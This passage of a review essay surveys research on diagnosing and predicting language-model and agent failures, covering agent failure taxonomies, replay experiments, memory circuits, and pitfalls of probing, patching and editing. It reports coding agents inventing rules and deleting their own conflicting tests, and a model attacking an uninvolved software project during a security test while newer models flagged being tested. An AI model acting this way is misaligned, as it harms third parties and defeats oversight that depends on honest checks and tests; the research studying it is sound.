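If all the examples contribute equally, Ψ is 1. In a collection of a hundred examples, it is 0.01 if only one contributes and 0.2 if only twenty contribute, all equally. If one example contributes 100 and each of the other 99 contributes 1, Ψ is about 0.04, even though the model uses the direction on every example. The ratio depends on which examples are included, so a direction for adding numbers would look specialised in a collection of novels and general in a collection of invoices. It also measures only how widely the model uses a direction, not whether the resulting answers are right. The colour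 rule for blue birds could have a ratio close to 1 and still fail on birds of another colour.

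## Failures of AI agents

Most of the failures described so far occur within a single answer, but an agent works in many steps. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses its next action. *ProbeAgent* (2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with a harness, the software that controls the model's input, carries out its actions and determines when to stop. Either part can cause a failure, and a mistake at step 5 may have no visible effect until step 40.

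### Why the cause is harder to trace

*Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 tasks, with seven models and three harnesses. It marks three moments in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent could no longer recover, and the first visible sign of failure. The decisive error usually came early, and often nothing looked wrong until recovery was impossible. For example, an agent might wrongly assume at step 3 that a file lists the month before the day, then write 30 steps of otherwise sound code. If someone patched activations at the final step, they would be studying a computation that worked properly on a false assumption.

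Some failures do not come from the model, so its activations would not explain them. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed coding runs into five types, one of which covers breakdowns between model and harness, such as a tool request that gets no reply or finished code that the harness loses.

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues) argues that agents violate the assumptions behind most methods for tracing circuits. Activation patching needs a clean run that matches the failing one, but two runs of an agent soon diverge because each action changes what the model reads next. The methods also assume that a few components or words are responsible for the behavior and that everything relevant happens inside the model. But if a website changes overnight, the same computation can succeed one day and fail the next.

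### Sorting failures with AutoFA

The usual response to agent failures is to read the records of failed runs and group them. NVIDIA released an open-source toolkit for this, AutoFA, in November 2026. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's post, describes two ways the toolkit sorts failures, starting with a fixed list of failure types from the company Scale AI. On BabyVision, a visual benchmark, 89% of the failures were labeled "observation failure", meaning that the model misread the picture. This label gives a developer little idea of what to change.

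AutoFA therefore also uses a coding agent, which reads the records, proposes more specific mechanisms that seem to recur, and writes a Python program to detect each one. This added 13 types to the list. One is failing to say that a question has no answer. In a question about a chart, a model had to name the line that stays above the others. In its written reasoning, the model correctly noted that the lines cross, but then argued that such questions usually expect a line, and named one. It did this in all three attempts. This type made up 26% of failures on BabyVision and 21% on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts.

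Coding agents also failed by following rules that nobody had given them. In one task, GLM-5.3 had to extend a scripting language so that programs could change a single character of a string. Programs could already read the last character at position −1. The agent assumed that negative positions were forbidden when writing, as they were for arrays, and deleted one of its own tests that conflicted with this assumption. It then failed a hidden test of writing to a negative position. Invented rules accounted for 9 of 35 failures by GLM-5.3, 10 of 47 by Kimi K3 and 10 of 48 by Qwen 3.8.

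Other answers were correct but marked as failures. With the finer list, 11% of the failures on CharXiv came from errors in the reference answers, and faulty tasks or grading accounted for 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks. Studies that examine only failures miss wrong answers that were marked correct because the reference answer was faulty.

People can distinguish faulty tasks from real agent errors quite reliably. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, which covers software tasks, human annotators reached agreement of 0.929 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached about 0.83. The distinction also matters for training, because a developer who mistakes a faulty task for an agent error will train the agent to avoid correct behaviour.

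NVIDIA compared AutoFA with a baseline method. According to Barlark, AutoFA produced 31 good failure types and the baseline one. Reviewers found that AutoFA's descriptions matched what the model had done in 78% to 90% of the cases they checked, compared with 60% to 69% for the baseline. But when NVIDIA pooled all four benchmarks, both methods scored 0.75.

These figures measure how well a description fits the behaviour, not what caused it. An agent might invent a rule because similar code in its training data follows that rule, because it lost track of the instructions, or because training rewarded it for finishing quickly. Kimi K3 invented the same rule as GLM-5.3 on the same task. The two models may have learned from similar data, but the wording of the task may also have led them to assume the rule. If so, a reviewer could reasonably blame the task.

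The agent's written reasoning cannot settle this, since a model can misdescribe its own method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining how it added numbers. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures with the same label can arise through different internal routes. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses fixed rules to detect 18 types of failure and treats each match only as a suspected failure that needs further analysis. It seems right to treat AutoFA's types the same way. NVIDIA suggests giving agents little or no reward in training when they delete a failing test, but has not yet shown that this prevents the failure. Linking failures to the training data that cause them remains a plan.

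### Replaying a run with one change

Researchers can test a suspected cause from outside the model by restoring the agent's files and transcript to an earlier state, changing one fact and letting the agent continue. They need to do this many times both with and without the change, because the same agent can act differently on each run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent in the string task fails 45 of 50 unchanged replays. If adding a sentence that says negative positions are allowed cuts this to 5, the omission contributed to the failures. If the agent still fails 45 times, the omission was not the problem.

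Replays can also show at which step the decisive error occurred. If 60% of the replays that start before step 10 succeed but only 5% of those that start after it do, the decisive error occurred at step 10. The logic is the same as in activation patching, except that the experimenter changes the text or the tools instead of the activations. This method identifies the event that mattered but not how the network processed it.

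Comparing records of past runs is easier than running new experiments but leaves more room for error. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examined why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on a set of command-line tasks. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was 7 points ahead. Transluce concludes that the time limit probably caused the drop. But comparing only those tasks leaves out the ones on which the newer model was slowest, and it might have failed some of them even with more time. Rerunning the tasks with a longer limit would show how many.

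*ProbeAgent* tests explanations for failures with new tasks instead of replays. Its system proposes an explanation for a failure, builds tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the setting, and checks whether the same agent repeats the mistake. Across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks, this produced 1,244 explained failures and 536 descriptions of failure types. A mistake that recurs in a new setting is less likely to be a peculiarity of the original task. But the new tasks may share some other feature that is the real cause, so researchers would also need matching tasks without the suspected condition to rule this out.

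In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project whose developers had no part in the test. AISI investigated by replaying variations of the test in simulation, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In one variation, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026), so a lack of that information cannot explain them, although the model may not have believed it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they would behave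 as well outside a test. In their summary, Järviniemi and colleagues describe evidence from actions, written reasoning and answers to questions, but do not mention the model's activations.

### Web agents that invent buttons

Aghzal and colleagues looked inside a model for the cause of a simpler failure. They gave Qwen2.5 7B tasks on live websites and, at each step, a list of the actions available on the page. Of the 2,071 actions the model chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

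The researchers first disturbed attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on steps where the model had chosen a valid action. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but the actions were mostly gibberish, unlike the plausible search boxes that the model invents on its own. The researchers then tried to repair the failure by tripling the output of selected heads and halving the output of selected MLP blocks. The last column of the table shows the net change in the share of valid actions, calculated from the published rates and assuming that they hold for all 2,071.

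| Heads amplified | MLP blocks halved | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled | Net change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in layer 22 | 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | +1.3 |
| All in layers 22 and 27 | 22–24 | 5.9% | 21.7% | −12.7 |
| Ten with the largest causal effect | 13, 15, 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | −0.9 |
| Ten with the largest causal effect | 22–24 | 4.5% | 4.6% | −1.6 |
| Ten whose activity differed most | 22–24 | 6.3% | 2.5% | +0.4 |

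Amplifying the heads that had mattered most in the one-at-a-time tests did more harm than good. The best result was the best of many attempts, so it may partly reflect luck. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the failure is spread over many interacting components. That is plausible, but multiplying whole heads by 3 is a crude intervention that could fail even if the cause were narrower. Activation patching showed that the list of actions matters. Restoring it at layer 27 after corrupting it recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of the valid action, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. It is still unknown which entries in the list mislead the model.

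### Signatures of memory operations

Many agents keep notes between conversations in a store outside the network, and an error in the store can cause a wrong answer much later. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied mem0, an open-source system that calls the model separately to write, manage and read its notes. The model writes by extracting facts from a conversation. It manages them by comparing each new fact with up to five similar stored ones and choosing whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. It reads by answering a question from five retrieved facts. In one case, the smallest model replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Every later answer about the car would then be wrong, even if the model read its notes correctly.

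The researchers used sparse substitutes for the MLP blocks, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and looked for the features that recur in each operation. They tested these features by setting the top ten to zero and measuring the average fall in the probability of the model's own preferred output. They then subtracted the fall caused by removing random active features from the same layers. The table shows the difference, where 0 means the chosen features matter no more than random ones.

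| Model | Writing | Managing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest model of each family, only managing has a detectable circuit. Mao and colleagues infer that small models can choose what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content, which would fit the car example. But the method holds attention fixed, so a small model could be writing and reading through attention heads that the method does not trace. The smallest Qwen model did have a detectable writing circuit with a different memory system, A-MEM, which prompts the model for keywords and tags.

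The signatures partly overlap. In the 8-billion-parameter model, writing shares about six of its 30 leading features with reading and three with managing. Writing and reading both rely on a group of features near layer 34. The model also uses these features to answer from ordinary text in its prompt.

### Attributing 193 failures

Mao and colleagues then used these features to decide which operation had caused a wrong answer. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 questions about long conversations and kept 193 failures. For each one, they repeated only the final reading step and removed 30 features associated with writing, then 30 for managing, then 30 for reading. The set whose removal lowered the probability of the answer most,

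d = p(intact) − p(features removed),

identified the operation to blame. If the answer had a probability of 0.60 and removing the three sets lowered it to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.45, the method would blame managing, with d = 0.35.

The internal method identified the assigned cause in 147 of 193 failures (76.2%). A language model that read the records of the run identified it in 141 (73.1%). With 193 failures, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the internal method may be no better than reading the records. Always choosing the most common operation would be correct for 79 failures, or 41% (the paper lists 51.0%, which does not match its own counts). The internal method's accuracy was 57.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 70.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

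The assigned causes are uncertain because they come from the system's records and a language model's verdicts, which agreed with human judges 79% to 84% of the time. A wrong verdict could count against a correct attribution or in favour of a wrong one. Replaying a failure with the missing fact restored to the store would identify the cause more directly. If the model then answered correctly, the fault lay in writing or managing, but if it still answered wrongly, reading was also at fault.

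It is also unclear why the method works. When the model fails to write a fact down, the error happens in an earlier call, which the method doesn't examine. The final call may just look different when the fact it needs is missing. And because the researchers found the features using only correct runs, those features may not include whatever causes the errors. The name circuit in GPT-2 has the same problem.

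Mao and colleagues multiplied the output of the writing and reading features, but this improved the percentage of facts that the system recalled only slightly.

| Change to the features | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 8B | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 79.4 | 24.0 | 96.8 |
| Unchanged | 83.8 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Multiplied by 5 | 21.8 | 93.2 | 79.4 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 96.4 |

Removing these features from the 8-billion-parameter model cut recall from 90.0% to 24.0%, which shows that its recall depends on them. Amplifying them fivefold raised recall by 3.2 points and correct answers from 57.4% to 59.8%, but amplifying them tenfold reduced correct answers. In the largest model, removing the features improved recall, the opposite of what one would expect if recall depended on them. Mao and colleagues do not consider amplification a practical repair yet and propose using the features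 to diagnose logged failures instead.

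## How a located cause can be mistaken

Mao and colleagues located features that a model seemed to use to write and read an agent's memories, but the largest model recalled more facts without them. A result like this may mean that the located features were not the cause. Localisation methods can return an answer even when a network contains nothing relevant, or when several other answers would fit equally well. A good control estimates how often the same method would seem to succeed if the proposed cause were wrong.

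### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models by running standard analyses on networks with random weights.

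One of its experiments tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, represents the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers trained a probe on each layer's activations for 1,000 sentences, and every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (100 + 1).

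The probes did not do significantly better on any layer of the trained BERT model than on the random copies. A random network still preserves information about which words a sentence contains, and a word such as "awful" strongly indicates sentiment. The probes could therefore do well without relying on anything BERT had learned.

Some findings pass this test. In Pythia-160m, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the input vectors for their names, explaining about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network, so training had added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

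Sparse autoencoders need the same baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of those models. To grade a feature, a separate language model described it from example texts, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples activated it. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores dropped to near chance in a control that gave a word a new random input vector each time it occurred, so the network could not recognise repeated words.

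The features of random and trained models differed more than their scores did. In random models, a feature tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A feature can therefore be easy to describe because it responds to a single token, which can happen even in an untrained network.

Earlier studies had found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They think chess is a special case because a useful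 chess concept need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language appear in few sentences. They also accept that a random network performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully. But such a description would not show what the network learned in training, so a high score alone is poor evidence of a learned cause.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation can beat a random baseline and still be only one of many that fit. For example, a network might copy its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and output 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who keeps A and sets B to zero still gets the right output for both values of X. Keeping only B works just as well, and so does keeping both. All three circuits are perfectly faithful, and preferring smaller circuits gives no reason to pick A over B.

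Further interventions can rule out circuits that earlier tests allowed. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1 but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, which rules out that circuit. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to argue that researchers should report all the explanations their tests allow and add interventions that distinguish them.

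Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a trained network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), or (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The researchers listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's neurons and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

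The researchers also tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they swapped in activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 different mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. So even a test that intervenes on the network can fail to show which algorithm it uses and which neurons carry it out.

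The total exaggerates the number of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in different neurons. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a model that has to use its capacity for many tasks might be less ambiguous. But wider networks had more explanations, and none of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

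Researchers can check a proposed cause by stating at least one competing hypothesis and finding a test for which the two predict different results, such as setting A to 1 in the two-unit network. Held-out inputs also help, because explanations that make the same predictions on the inputs used to find them may make different predictions on others. For example, the name circuit in GPT-2 matched nearly all of the model's correct choices but failed to reproduce most of its errors.

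### Tracing a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a model processes a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it, even though that location seems the natural place to make the change.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues developed in 2022. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns.

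To change facts, they used ROME, a method from the same 2022 work that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Edits at layer 6, the default, had an average success of 99% across 652 facts that GPT-J knew.

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should be more successful when the tracing effect is larger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

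Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for any measurement to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained much less of the variation in these tests, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to what layer choice explained. It added most when the editing task copied the tracing set-up and made the model give the right answer despite the noise.

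One proposed explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing shows where a fact is carried, while editing shows where a change has the most influence. There was a similar mismatch in the typing-error experiments between the layers that change most and those where patching helps.

### Successful edits at random locations

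Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then added to each chosen head's output a steering vector calculated from that head's activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, and the chosen heads worked much better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

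That would usually count as a successful control. But the same activations had determined both which heads were chosen and what the vectors were, so heads with poor probes may simply have received poor vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets now often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit with no restriction on heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each worked about as well as the unrestricted edit, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

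A matched random control should therefore edit the same number of randomly chosen components, with the same opportunity to find a good edit. Matching matters less when the intervention only suppresses components, as in the CLIP experiments, because suppression does not train new behaviour into them. The truthfulness result is only one example, and the heads chosen by probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But it shows that a successful edit can reveal what a component can control without revealing what it normally does.

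### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values

h = (x, 0, x),

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore returns its input, using only the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

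Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and wants to patch in the value from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But the researcher might instead patch along the direction that points equally towards the first and second units. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and patching along the diagonal adds half of this difference to each of the two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is

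2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

A patch can work perfectly even when neither of the two units it changes carries the signal in normal use. One unit differs between inputs, but the network ignores that difference. The patch uses it to activate the other unit, which is normally silent but can affect the output.

The same thing can happen in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction in its activations that encodes which of two names came first. They chose the direction whose patch changed the answer most. Patching this direction in the MLP block of layer 8 cut the correct name's lead by 46.7%, but patching the whole block did not reduce it. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that block's neuron activations have no effect on its output, so the search could use many differences that the output does not depend on.

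A control experiment removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. This should have made little difference if the direction had carried the signal, but the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In a similar test of a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Further experiments also supported the residual stream direction's role in the model's normal computation, so the problem does not affect every search for a direction.

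Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. An edit could therefore activate a normally inactive pathway that produces the new answer, whatever the layer stored before. This may explain why editing can change facts in layers that do not store them.

Researchers disagree about how often such routes mislead them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues disputed that the problem is common in practice. The wider problem of unusual internal states does seem common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside a network's natural range, and that some experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15. An unusual state can be harmless, for instance if later layers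 ignore the difference.

Researchers can check for unusual states by measuring how far a patched activation lies from the component's ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses a distance D, the square root of the kind of score that Mondorf and colleagues used to find difficult maths problems. By default, it flags any activation with D above 2 and treats it as potentially harmful if the patch also has a considerable effect on the output. But if activations follow a bell curve in 100 dimensions, an ordinary one has a D of about 10 and would be flagged, so researchers should set the threshold using held-out ordinary activations. Researchers would also expect a real cause to have a large effect, so the flag doesn't prove that the result is an artefact. It is a reason to repeat the experiment with a gentler intervention, such as a value from another normal input.

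### What a successful repair proves

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, locate and repair maths errors in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method searches the MLP weight matrices for rows whose suppression corrects wrong answers without changing answers that were already right. It first trains an on-off switch for each row using corrected solutions, then adjusts the switches according to how well the model solves problems with those rows off. Finally, it turns any rows that don't need to be off back on and retrains only those still off.

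For each model, the researchers made five sets of 100 problems, each based on one recurring error. To test whether the rows were tied to particular wordings, they rewrote the problems without changing the mathematics and suppressed the same rows again. For two sets per model, they also repeated the whole search on the rewritten problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent for those sets.

| Model and type of problem | Original wording: before → after | Rewritten: before → same rows off | Rewritten: new rows off |
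|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading premise | 2 → 93 | 28 → 42 | 95 |
| Qwen, tracking a changing quantity | 1 → 91 | 17 → 25 | 95 |
| Llama, gap to a total | 1 → 95 | 25 → 60 | 94 |
| Llama, percentage risk | 6 → 95 | 26 → 92 | 96 |

Each set contained less than 1% of the available rows, but both models have about a million, so even 0.3% is about 3,000 rows fitted to 100 versions of one problem. The scores also include problems used in the search, so the rewritten problems are a better test. On those, the original rows raised accuracy by an average of 46.2 points in Llama but only 15.0 in Qwen across all five sets, so much of the benefit in Qwen depended on the original wording.

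A new search restored accuracy to about 95% every time. This could mean different wordings cause errors in different rows, or that the search can find a helpful set of rows for almost any group of similar problems. Comparing the old rows with the new ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

Liu and colleagues also compared the chosen rows with ten random sets of the same size, for two types of problem per model. Suppressing the random rows gave an average accuracy of 0% to 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the chosen rows. This is good evidence that the choice of rows matters for suppression. But the researchers did not retrain the random rows, and the truthfulness experiment suggests that retraining them might also have worked. The control therefore does not show that the final repair depends on the location.

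After one search on a mixture of errors, retraining only the selected rows of weights raised accuracy on GSM8K's standard test problems from 80% to 91% in Qwen and from 73% to 77% in Llama. Average scores on eight other tests stayed the same in Qwen and fell by 1.1 points in Llama. Ordinary adapter training on the same errors, which was not restricted to those rows, raised Qwen's GSM8K accuracy to 88% but lowered Llama's to 50%. These results show that changing a small set of weights can correct errors on new problems with little damage, but not that the errors originated in those weights.

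### The case for imperfect localisation

A developer may not need to know the true location of a failure's cause. If suppressing some heads makes CLIP ignore misleading notes, the suppression is useful even if suppressing other heads would work equally well. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended their search for directions on similar grounds, arguing that an explanation is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model, even when it relies on a normally inactive pathway.

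Localisation can also narrow a search without identifying the best layer. Causal tracing pointed to MLP blocks at the last token of a subject's name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, since a rough result can suggest a hypothesis to test later.

But a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. For a repair, the baseline is the same amount of training at random locations, with both tested on problems that weren't used in the search. If the random locations did equally well, the repair would still be useful, but the developer could skip the localisation.

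## Predicting failures from a model's internals

Researchers who explain a failure afterwards already know which answers were wrong and can adjust the explanation until it fits. They can't do this when they have to predict which of a model's correct answers will become wrong when the input changes. In the easier version of this task, they can use the model's activations on the changed input but don't have the right answer. In the stricter version, they can use only the original input and have to predict whether a correct answer would stay correct under changes the model has not yet been given.

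Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a predictor finds failures. If 90 of 100 correct answers stay correct after the question is reworded, a predictor that never predicts failure is 90% accurate but finds no failures. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Any method that uses a model's internals also has to beat the model's confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which takes little compute to obtain.

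### Checking a known causal variable

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from tasks for which researchers know at least part of the algorithm a model uses. In the name-completion task, for example, one variable in the algorithm is whether the right name comes first or second. To find where Llama 3 8B represents such a variable, they use activation patching between two prompts, restricted to a few directions. It replaces the first prompt's activation h₁ with

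h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁),

where h₂ is the second prompt's activation and P is a projection onto those directions. They train P until the swap changes the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.

Their main prediction method, counterfactual simulation, inserts the variable from a new prompt into several older prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the model answers the new prompt with the second name. If inserting the variable into ten older prompts makes the model choose the second name in nine of them, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the position clearly, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

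The other method, value probing, trains a linear classifier on the same directions to distinguish "first" from "second". The score is the classifier's confidence, so an activation halfway between the two values scores low. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

The researchers tested five tasks: completing names, judging whether a price lies in a given range, recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). They then chose ten changes that lowered the model's accuracy but should not affect how a task is solved. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC on familiar inputs and after six of the changes, using the best of four confidence scores in each case.

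| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Names, another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, another language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.908 → 0.939 |
| RAVEL, new worked examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
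| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation for prices and UnlearnHP, and confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation for MMLU. After the inputs were changed, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests. Value probing was much less reliable. For names in another language it scored 0.611, well below the score for confidence.

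The near-perfect result for names calls for some caution, because Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. Working it out from the prompt means solving the task, and one could then simply check the model's answer. Taking it from the model's answer avoids this problem, but a model that clearly represents the wrong position would also get a high score. The method also depends on how much researchers know about the algorithm. For MMLU they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and the advantage over confidence was small.

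A representation can have a strong causal effect on a model's answer and still predict its errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found this for some representations in early layers. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### The same methods on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both methods to models that judge their own programs. A model writes a program and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct, and the predictor estimates whether that verdict is right. The table gives the predictor's average AUROC on the programming language it was trained on and on a different one.

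| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.808 → 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of ±0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. Changing the benchmark lowered scores more than changing the language did. When Campos and colleagues trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder on competition puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor scored between 0.453 and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552.

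They also compared the learned directions with random sets of six directions as a control. For Qwen3-Coder, the learned directions scored 0.70 to 0.75 on new languages, and the random ones scored 0.48 to 0.61. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the learned directions changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but those directions predicted errors no better than random ones. Directions that control a verdict may therefore contain little information about whether it is right.

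Much of the predictors' signal comes from the difficulty of the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62 on new languages. They also used probes to predict whether the programs themselves would pass their tests. A probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.891 on familiar languages, compared with 0.886 for a probe also given the program. Such predictors can help developers decide which problems need checking, but they are little help in choosing among several solutions to one problem.

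*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of which questions the model would get right once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. In at least some models, then, hidden states can contain information about correctness beyond the question's difficulty.

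### Probes trained on other data

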